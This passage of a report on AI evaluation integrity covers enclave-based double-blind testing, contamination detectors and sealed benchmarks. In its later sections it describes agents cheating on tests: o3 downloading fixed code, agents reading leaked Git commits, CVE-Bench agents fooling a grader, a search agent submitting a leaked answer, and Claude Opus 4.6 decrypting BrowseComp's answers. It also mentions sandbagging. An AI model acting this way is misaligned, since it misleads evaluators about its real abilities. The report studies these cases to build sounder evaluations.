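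Secure hardware added only about 1% to the running time for Llama 2 but 18% for BERT, a much smaller language model. All the models and datasets were public, so no confidential material was at risk.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightweight member of its family. Its model card dates from July 2025 (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, 2025), so the model was over a year old. Google held the weights. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of its AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted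 the prompts and graded the answers. The software that coordinated the test was PySyft, developed by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, also using PySyft.

Each test ran in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Trask and colleagues set out the intended procedure:

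1. One party rents the enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its hash. The chip signs the record with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed record is called an attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If everything matches, it uploads its weights or prompts, along with its code, through an encrypted connection.
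4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, as long as an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular piece of software. Somebody still has to read the software to know that it doesn't copy the prompts. Attesting to the software also doesn't show that the tested weights are the ones customers use. To show that, the developer could publish a hash of the tested weights and have its commercial servers attest to the same hash.

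In the pilot, Google couldn't meet the conditions for step 4. Gemini runs on proprietary code, and rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and get an identical copy, which is the usual way to confirm which software a hash represents. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

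An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, which is less reassuring when the cloud company also developed the model. Someone with physical access to the hardware may also be able to break the protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between processor and memory and extract the keys behind attestations on Intel's secure hardware. The pilot used the same Intel technology, in Google's data centres. There is no sign that Google tried anything like this. But the announcement's claim that Google "cannot see" the prompts is stronger than the technical report supports. The report supports only the claim that Google would have had to subvert its own systems to see them.

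The technical report contains no scores. Its figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, so Rajore and colleagues' older measurements remain the better evidence on speed. The pilot adds evidence that two organisations will put real secrets into an enclave, whereas a 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI used only GPT-2 and five sample questions from a public dataset. Neither trial measured how much contamination the method prevents. The AILuminate prompts test whether a model produces harmful content, which is closer to evaluating propensity than capability, although the same procedure would work for either.

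Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The pilot needed one graphics processor, and the next step is to extend the method to the largest models, which need many working together. Another use is in medical AI. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a service that tests models on patient data while hiding both the data and the model's code.

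Hiding the questions could also help against sandbagging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the test could train a model to underperform on its tasks. A double-blind test makes this harder, but a model could still underperform on a whole subject, such as virology, even if its developer has never seen the questions.

### How far the comparison with human exams goes

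Wohnig and colleagues ask why AI systems should face looser standards than people taking the SAT, the American college admissions test. Supervision does affect people's scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without a supervisor (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31), which would lift someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to look up online.

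Unsupervised scores are still informative. Chan and Ahn (2023) studied 18 university courses that moved their exams online during the pandemic and found a correlation of about 0.59 between students' supervised and unsupervised results.

These figures don't apply to training contamination. Supervision mainly stops people from looking things up or getting help during an exam, and the AI equivalent is an agent retrieving answers during a test. Supervision can't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training. The human evidence therefore gives some support to supervising agents and choosing questions that are hard to look up, but evaluators can't use it to estimate how much a sealed test would lower a chatbot's score.

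In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT. They note that human test takers remember only part of an exam and are unlikely to spread it widely, whereas a developer can log the whole test.

Software can also be copied and rerun, which helps both developers and evaluators. A developer can rehearse thousands of copies on practice tests and enter the best one. Evaluators can run fresh copies of one model a hundred times to see how much its score varies by chance, or give an old model a new exam to check whether the exam got harder. Examiners can't do either with people, because sitting an exam changes the candidate. A hash identifies a set of weights far more reliably than a photo identifies a student, but an evaluator who has access only to an endpoint can't use it.

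### What secrecy hides

The main objection to sealed tests is that outsiders can't find the bad questions, as happened with FrontierMath. GSM8K's questions were public, so Vendrow and colleagues (2025) could clean them up and publish the result as GSM8K-Platinum. The cleaned version revealed a large difference between two models that mistakes in the original had hidden. According to Cruz and Aji, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

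Private curators may also have conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that sells access to its benchmark, or consulting to the developers it ranks, may subtly shape the test to suit its clients. Scale AI, for example, runs the private SEAL leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring thresholds, but publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT works roughly this way. Its operator keeps live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

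Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. In a model by Ederer and colleagues (2018), an employer rewards a worker on several measures without revealing how much each one counts, so the worker spreads effort across all of them. Keeping the weights secret can work better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows their own strengths better than the employer does. AI developers surely know more about their models than test designers do. It is much less clear that a company competing for the top of a leaderboard dislikes risk, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions.

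Publishing a test's design, including the rule for selecting questions, can expose some kinds of bias without revealing any questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that a chosen set of models had failed. Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions, and the organisers keep only those that the first solves and the second fails. The first will score 100% and the second 0%, although they are equally able.

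But a public design doesn't reveal wrong answers in the key, which were the problem with GSM8K. Somebody has to read the questions to find them. Rajore and colleagues propose using confidential computing and cryptography to let an auditor check a private test's quality. The LLM Olympiad and PeerBench would publish the questions after use so that anyone can check them. By then, though, people may have acted on the scores, and the organisers need new questions. Because good tests are hard to write, Wohnig and colleagues consider releasing only some of the questions after each round, but any errors in the rest would stay hidden longer.

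## Can contamination be detected once a model is trained?

Most benchmarks are public, so evaluators often have to ask whether a finished model was trained on the test. They can sometimes show that it was, but each detection method relies on one kind of trace, and training on a test doesn't always leave that trace.

The methods differ in the access they need:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Statistic |
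|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data | Share of test questions whose wording also occurs in the training data |
| Canary string | Training data or token probabilities | Presence of the string, or its probability compared with random strings |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | How predictable a single passage is to the model |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and similar unseen questions | Whether the suspect questions look more familiar than the unseen ones |
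| Question-order test | Token probabilities and a benchmark in arbitrary order | How much likelier the published order is than a shuffled one |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Share of questions that become less likely after another question from the same set |
| Fresh twin | The model's answers and a new, matched test | Difference between the two scores |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model. Commercial APIs generally don't return them for text the user supplies, so most of the methods in the table can't be used on the leading models.

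### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions, looking for exact wording or near matches, or using a second language model to recognise paraphrases. This method doesn't depend on a theory of how models memorise, but it requires access to the training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed training set, so in practice only the developer can run this check on a leading model.

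A match between a test and the training data can also be a false positive. SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia will show heavy overlap with it even if the questions and answers never leaked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives this example.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can exclude any document containing it from training data. Outsiders can also test a trained model for the string. If the model assigns it a much higher probability than other random strings of the same length, some document containing it was almost certainly in the training data. But that document may have been a web page about the benchmark that included none of the questions, and someone who copies the questions to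 another site may omit the string.

### Reading the model's probabilities

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular passage was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses perplexity, which for a passage of *T* tokens is exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A low value means the model predicted the passage well, possibly because the passage was in its training data.

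Some passages are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so easy prediction doesn't prove contamination. One refinement averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen passage should contain a few that the model predicts poorly. Another compares the model's predictions with how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination, sorted the papers' assumptions into eight kinds, and judged that six could fail in some conditions. They tested three of the eight on open models, using up to 1,000 passages that a model had trained on and up to 1,000 unseen passages from the same source. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random seen passage as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. On data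 from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the detectors averaged between 49% and 53% in the example datasets they report. On data from fine-tuning, a later, much smaller stage, results varied widely, and one detector reached 99.4% on one medical dataset.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models learn the general patterns of a huge pretraining corpus without memorising most individual passages. When they took the seen and unseen passages from different sources, the detection results depended mainly on which source was easier to predict. This may explain some earlier successes at telling apart Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's release, since a detector could do well by recognising newer topics.

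Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, combines many weak signals. The evaluator computes several membership scores for each suspect question and for each question in a comparison set that the model has certainly not seen. The evaluator then fits a simple classifier on part of the data to combine the scores, and uses a statistical test on the rest to check whether the suspect questions score as more likely to have been in the training data than the comparison questions. This works only if the two sets are alike in every respect except that the model may have trained on one of them. A later variant, post-hoc dataset inference, uses a small language model to write the comparison set.

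#### The question-order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to detect contamination that avoids the problem of easy questions. If a benchmark lists its questions in random order, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

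The evaluator joins the questions together in their published order and computes the probability of the whole text, then does the same for random shuffles. If *b* out of *m* shuffles are likelier than the published order, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The test controls false positives because, with 99 shuffles and a clean model, the published order will be likeliest only one time in 100. The versions differ only in the order of the questions, so it doesn't matter how easy, famous or well written the questions are.

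A very small p-value would take an enormous number of shuffles, so the practical version of the test splits the benchmark into blocks (50 in the main experiments). For each block, it takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. A t-test then checks whether the mean difference is greater than zero. This makes the computation manageable, but the guarantee becomes approximate.

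Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data to which they had added ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, each with a p-value below one in ten billion, and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs it detected some sets with as few as two copies, and the threshold for detection was around four.

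An audit of four open models on eight public benchmarks found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline after accounting for the number of tests (about 30).

The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. The test flagged some of the subject files in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, for two models that could not have trained on them. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files were not in random order and left them out. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports positive results for several multilingual benchmarks on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The results for two of those benchmarks are somewhat doubtful, because XQuAD has several questions on each paragraph and XRiSAWOZ consists of dialogues, so an uncontaminated model might assign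 a higher probability to the natural order of either. However, the test did not flag the Gemma base model, which a natural order should also have affected. Benchmark authors could remove this doubt by shuffling their questions before release and saying so.

Even on a well-shuffled benchmark, the test detects contamination only if the benchmark file entered the training data more or less intact. It will miss reworded questions and questions that were collected separately from different web pages.

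#### Adding an example

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method from NVIDIA. CoDeC computes the probability a model assigns to each benchmark question, first alone and then after another question from the same benchmark. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra question usually helps by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra question adds little and may disrupt the memorised sequence. The score is the percentage of questions that become less likely when the extra question is added.

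CoDeC tests whether a model saw a dataset during training. Across 13 models with known training data, it distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three simpler methods. A CoDeC score above 80% counts as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the paper recommends comparing several models on the same dataset.

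That contrast was fairly easy because the datasets differed in more than exposure. The seen datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. Other experiments in the paper show that exposure itself raises the score. Fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets raised it above 90% every time.

When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had not seen. This is a serious limitation for an audit. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave alone, and an evaluator needs to know which of the two the model trained on.

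### Detectors outside the laboratory

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models, most of them instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). For most of the models, it was known whether they were contaminated. The methods were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%, counting inconclusive results as failures.

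The first experiment used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The researchers used only 2,000 documents from each part of the corpus, about the size of a benchmark. Dataset inference, using comparison documents from the same source, was right in 28 of 32 checks. CoDeC was right in 16, because it flagged everything, including documents the models had not seen. The post-hoc variant, which uses artificial comparison texts, was right in 12. Its text generator had too little training data, so its texts were easy to tell from real ones. With a generator trained on nearly the full data, the variant was right in 23.

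The second experiment, which was closer to a real audit, used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers document its training data. They trained it on the training split of GSM8K, but not on the test split, and on neither split of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on three sizes of the model, comparing each benchmark's training split with its test split. The method flagged all three training splits at every size, giving three correct detections and six false alarms.

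This is probably because a benchmark's training and test splits are less alike than they seem. If the test questions are a little harder or come from slightly different sources, any model will appear more familiar with the training questions. Auditors would naturally use the test split for comparison, so this could easily lead to false accusations of contamination.

Dataset inference was right in 12 of the 18 checks on OLMo 2, and CoDeC in 9. Answering "clean" every time would have been right in 15. The post-hoc variant scored higher, with 13 correct out of the 15 checks it could run, but 12 of those had no contamination to find.

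On seven medical models, by contrast, dataset inference missed known training on one set of medical exam questions in every model and on another set in three. It never wrongly flagged the test splits as training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues then applied the methods to company models whose training data is not fully public. Google's Gemma 3 showed fewer signs of contamination than Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and they infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on GSM8K's training split. The same methods had missed known training elsewhere, which weakens this inference. Flags on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 would not show wrongdoing, because developers are allowed to train on that split.

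Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, make detection harder still. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks, then checked whether ten detectors could tell those questions from the other half. The detectors' performance depended heavily on how the model had been trained. In one setting, the best detector averaged an AUROC of 89%. In another, with four reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the best averaged about 60% and most were close to 50%, even though contamination had raised these models' average scores by 3 to 12 points.

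In the second setting, the models' confidence rose about as much on similar questions they had not seen as on the questions they had trained on. Most detectors rely on a gap between the two, and here there was almost none. This suggests that part of the gain came from getting better at that kind of question, which is closer to distributional contamination than to plain memorisation. Wang and colleagues did not test dataset inference, the question-order test or CoDeC, so their results don't directly show how well those methods would work.

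### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose that half of all models trained on a benchmark, and that a detector flags 20% of those models and 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 100 contaminated ones and 5 clean ones, so a flagged model is about 95% likely to be contaminated. Of the 895 models that pass, 400 are contaminated, so passing lowers the probability of contamination only from 50% to about 45%.

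A detector that misses most contamination can still provide strong evidence when it returns a positive result, as long as false alarms are rare. Evaluators can set the false-alarm rate of the question-order test if the benchmark's questions are in random order. They can't be sure of the rate for dataset inference. Its threshold nominally allowed false alarms 10% of the time, but it raised one every time on the training splits that OLMo 2 had never seen.

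A negative result is more informative if evaluators know how sensitive the detector is. Oren and colleagues measured their detector's sensitivity by planting test sets in a model's training data. They could then argue that most of the benchmarks had probably not appeared more than 2 to 10 times in the training data of the models they audited. This conclusion applies only to word-for-word copies of the whole file, not to paraphrases or derivative contamination.

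### Comparing an old test with a fresh twin

Another approach is to check whether the model scores as well on new questions, without trying to determine what it has seen. This requires only the model's answers, so it works through an API. Unlike the probability-based methods, it also estimates how inflated the original score is.

In 2024 Scale AI built a counterpart to GSM8K called GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how human workers wrote new problems without help from language models, matching the originals for the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. The final set included 1,205 of the 2,108 initial problems.

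The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, so the researchers checked this. When people were shown four old problems and one new one and asked to find the new one, they picked it 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models that predated GSM8K or had trained only on earlier data did about equally well on both tests.

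Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops (Spearman's *r*² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. It was probably not the only cause, since developers can also overfit by choosing the model version that does best on GSM8K or by training on artificial problems in the same style. For judging how good a model is at arithmetic, the size of the drop matters more than its cause.

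Overfitting didn't mean that a model couldn't reason. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A heavily contaminated model can therefore show a small gap, but in that case the contamination had little effect on the score.

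Few new tests match the difficulty of the old one as closely as GSM1k matches GSM8K. ConStat, a 2024 method by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, uses other models' scores to account for a difference in difficulty. It estimates the usual relationship between scores on the old and new tests, then checks whether the suspect model does better on the old test than its score on the new one predicts. The comparison of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams worked in a similar way, but with human contestants as the baseline. If all the models, including the suspect one, trained on the old test to a similar degree, ConStat's baseline includes the inflation and the method can't detect it.

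#### How large a gap has to be

Chance affects both scores, so small tests can reveal only very large gaps. If a model's true accuracy is *p* on both tests, and each has *n* independent questions, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error.

At 70% accuracy and 1,000 questions per test, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(0.42/1000) = 0.0205, so a difference must exceed about 4 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 questions per test, as in the AIME, the standard error is √(0.42/30) = 0.118, and the threshold rises to about 23 points. A model could score 80% on the old exam and 60% on the new one without the difference being significant.

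Those are the smallest measured gaps that would count as significant. If the true gap is exactly that large, the measured gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 6 points with 1,000 questions and 33 points with 30.

GSM8K's test split has 1,319 problems, so for a model with 70% accuracy, the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores must be about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. The largest drops on GSM1k are well above that, but a 2-point drop for a single model is weak evidence of contamination. Among 50 clean models, two or three would show a significant gap in one direction or the other by chance, so the consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families are better evidence than any one model's result.

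*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that only 16% of the benchmark papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Evaluators without access to token probabilities can ask a model to reproduce something it should not know. Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked three leading models to guess it. The models succeeded much more often on older benchmarks than on newly generated questions. But they also guessed some of the new ones, probably because wrong options often follow a pattern. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence of contamination by itself, and evaluators need new questions to measure how often models guess correctly without having seen the question.

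OpenAI used a similar approach on SWE-bench Verified, its 2024 selection of 500 software repair tasks. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports two problems and recommends that other developers stop using the benchmark too.

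One problem was faulty questions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the task description left out.

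These flaws are unrelated to contamination, and they mostly lower scores. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, and the audit concentrated on tasks that were difficult for o3. That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could pass none of those, it could score at most about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the limit.

The faulty tasks also helped in investigating the other problem, contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it. The model may have learned this from the software's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but either way it had information that the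 task was not supposed to provide.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much of it.

The published examples vary in strength. Gemini's is the most convincing because the model reproduced details of the task and the exact fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 received part of the task description and produced the fix, including a condition that the description did not mention. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the official fix deleted those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, and an agent taking the test can read them. This example shows that Claude had memorised part of the program,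 but it is poor evidence that Claude had memorised the answer.

Together, the examples are good evidence that some of the tasks had reached more than one developer's training data, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 solutions each model could recall, and it had no matched set of new tasks on which to measure a drop in scores. Its decision to stop reporting the benchmark was still reasonable, because with scores around 80%, a further gain could come from better programming, remembered answers or lucky guesses about what a faulty test required.

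OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete solution. But a benchmark with little contamination can still have other faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some reject correct repairs, while others have tests so weak that incomplete repairs can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

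## Can a test environment keep agents from finding answers or fooling the grader?

To keep agents from finding answers or fooling the grader, evaluators can delete answers from the sandbox, restrict network access and move the grader out of the agent's reach. Several teams have measured how these changes affect scores and found drops ranging from zero to about 20 points, depending on the model, the test and the prompt.

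### What each part of a test can give away

Most agent tests run in a container, a self-contained package of software and files for one task. In a SWE-bench task, the container holds a program's code from just before somebody fixed a bug. The agent gets the bug report and edits the code. According to Epoch AI, the evaluator then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and the tests that passed before, which should still pass.

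The container may include the project's later history, and with it the fix. Its installed software can also be too new. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug and couldn't, because the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. (Jain's employer, Cursor, makes an AI coding tool and its own models.)

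Agents can use tools and network access to find a task's solution. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had used a package manager, a tool for installing software, to download the newest version of a library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected code. Task files can also contain answers. CAISI found the flag (the answer) for one Cybench challenge in a configuration file the agents could access, and some SWE-bench bug reports include the fix.

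Graders usually fail because they check too little. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability, and the grader passed them because it checked only for the effect.

### Removing later versions of the code

Most software projects use Git, which stores each saved version of the code as a "commit". In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified found that its containers still held commits made after the bug in the task was fixed. The maintainers' code for removing these commits had missed some, and they have since corrected it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out that because SWE-bench publishes the logs of leaderboard submissions, other people could check how much the leak had affected the results.

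The same leak existed in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, had been cleaned only for Python projects. After the researchers removed the later commits from the other projects, none of eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5. The researchers ran each model only once per condition, so the individual figures are rough, but if the history had made no difference, at least one model would probably have scored higher by chance.

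The best measurement comes from Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran models on all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, first in the official containers and then in copies without the later commits. Everything else in the containers stayed the same, including the project's earlier history, and the internet was off in both conditions. These are some of the results:

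| Model | Later commits available | Later commits removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.4% | 49.7% | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

The other 11 models' scores changed by less than 2 points, but the leak badly distorted some comparisons. For example, Qwen3-Coder Next was level with Claude Opus 4.6 in the official containers but trailed it by 7 points in the cleaned ones.

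Removing a large leak may barely lower a model's score if the model never looked for the leaked answers. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project's history before editing, its score in the official containers rose to 66.8%, 17 points above its score in the cleaned ones. An evaluator who tested this model only with the ordinary prompt would have concluded that the later commits hardly mattered.

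Removing the fix from the commit history measures its effect on scores better than counting the runs in which an agent opened it. GPT-5.4 opened the commit containing the fix and then passed in 5.3% of tasks, but its score fell only 3.3 points when the commit was removed, presumably because it could solve some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 opened the commit and passed in 4.7% of tasks, and its score fell 6.9 points. The count misses other ways of learning from the history, such as reading a neighbouring commit that contains the same change.

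Even if the fix is removed from the project's history, an agent may still find it on the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) concludes from its own cases that blocking only one of these sources is not enough. When Jain blocked both on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Before the change, Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the web in 57% of its runs and in the project's history in 9%.

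An automated audit concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Runs with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve anything. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, then even without retrieving the fix it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks it had cheated on.

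Jain found a change of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6, while Gupta and colleagues found 6.9 points. The difference may come from the harness, since Gupta and colleagues encourage models to use tools heavily, which could lead the models to read more of the history. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Researchers therefore can't use an inflation figure from one team's setup to correct another team's score.

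### Blocking sites that host answers

Some tests are meant for agents that search the web, so the evaluator can't cut off the agents' internet access. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents made by Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents came across a copy of the test with answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one run, an agent calculated its own answer, saw that it differed from the one in the copy, and submitted the copy's answer.

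These questions might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. There were so few of these questions that the drop lowers the score on the whole exam by at most about half a point, but that could still change the order of closely ranked models.

Blocking one site still leaves agents with access to others. When Han and colleagues restricted search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search. This suggests that later pages were helping the agents, although some of that help may have been legitimate. Date filters also let some later material through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) judge these filters insufficient for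 tests in which a model must "predict" past events, and recommend using a frozen copy of the web instead.

Agents come across answers to older exams more often. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, it came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. A commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. They mostly compare questions that leaked with questions that didn't, which is weaker evidence than asking the same questions with and without the leaks, because widely copied questions may be easier.

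#### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI published the answers in encrypted form so that an agent wouldn't come across them in an ordinary search. In early 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained them anyway during a test.

According to The Decoder, the model first searched for the answer as intended. It then treated the question as a possible benchmark item and checked known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp. Everything needed to decrypt the answers was public. The first copy of the encrypted answers it found was in a format its web tool couldn't handle, so it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

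The effect on the reported score was tiny, a drop from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best run with several cooperating agents, Anthropic flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic then blocked the pages containing the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right.

Encrypting the answers protects against accidental discovery and agents that don't try very hard. A blocklist covers only the copies that the evaluator knows about. Both controls become weaker as agents get better at searching, which is the ability BrowseComp is meant to measure.

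### Cutting the network

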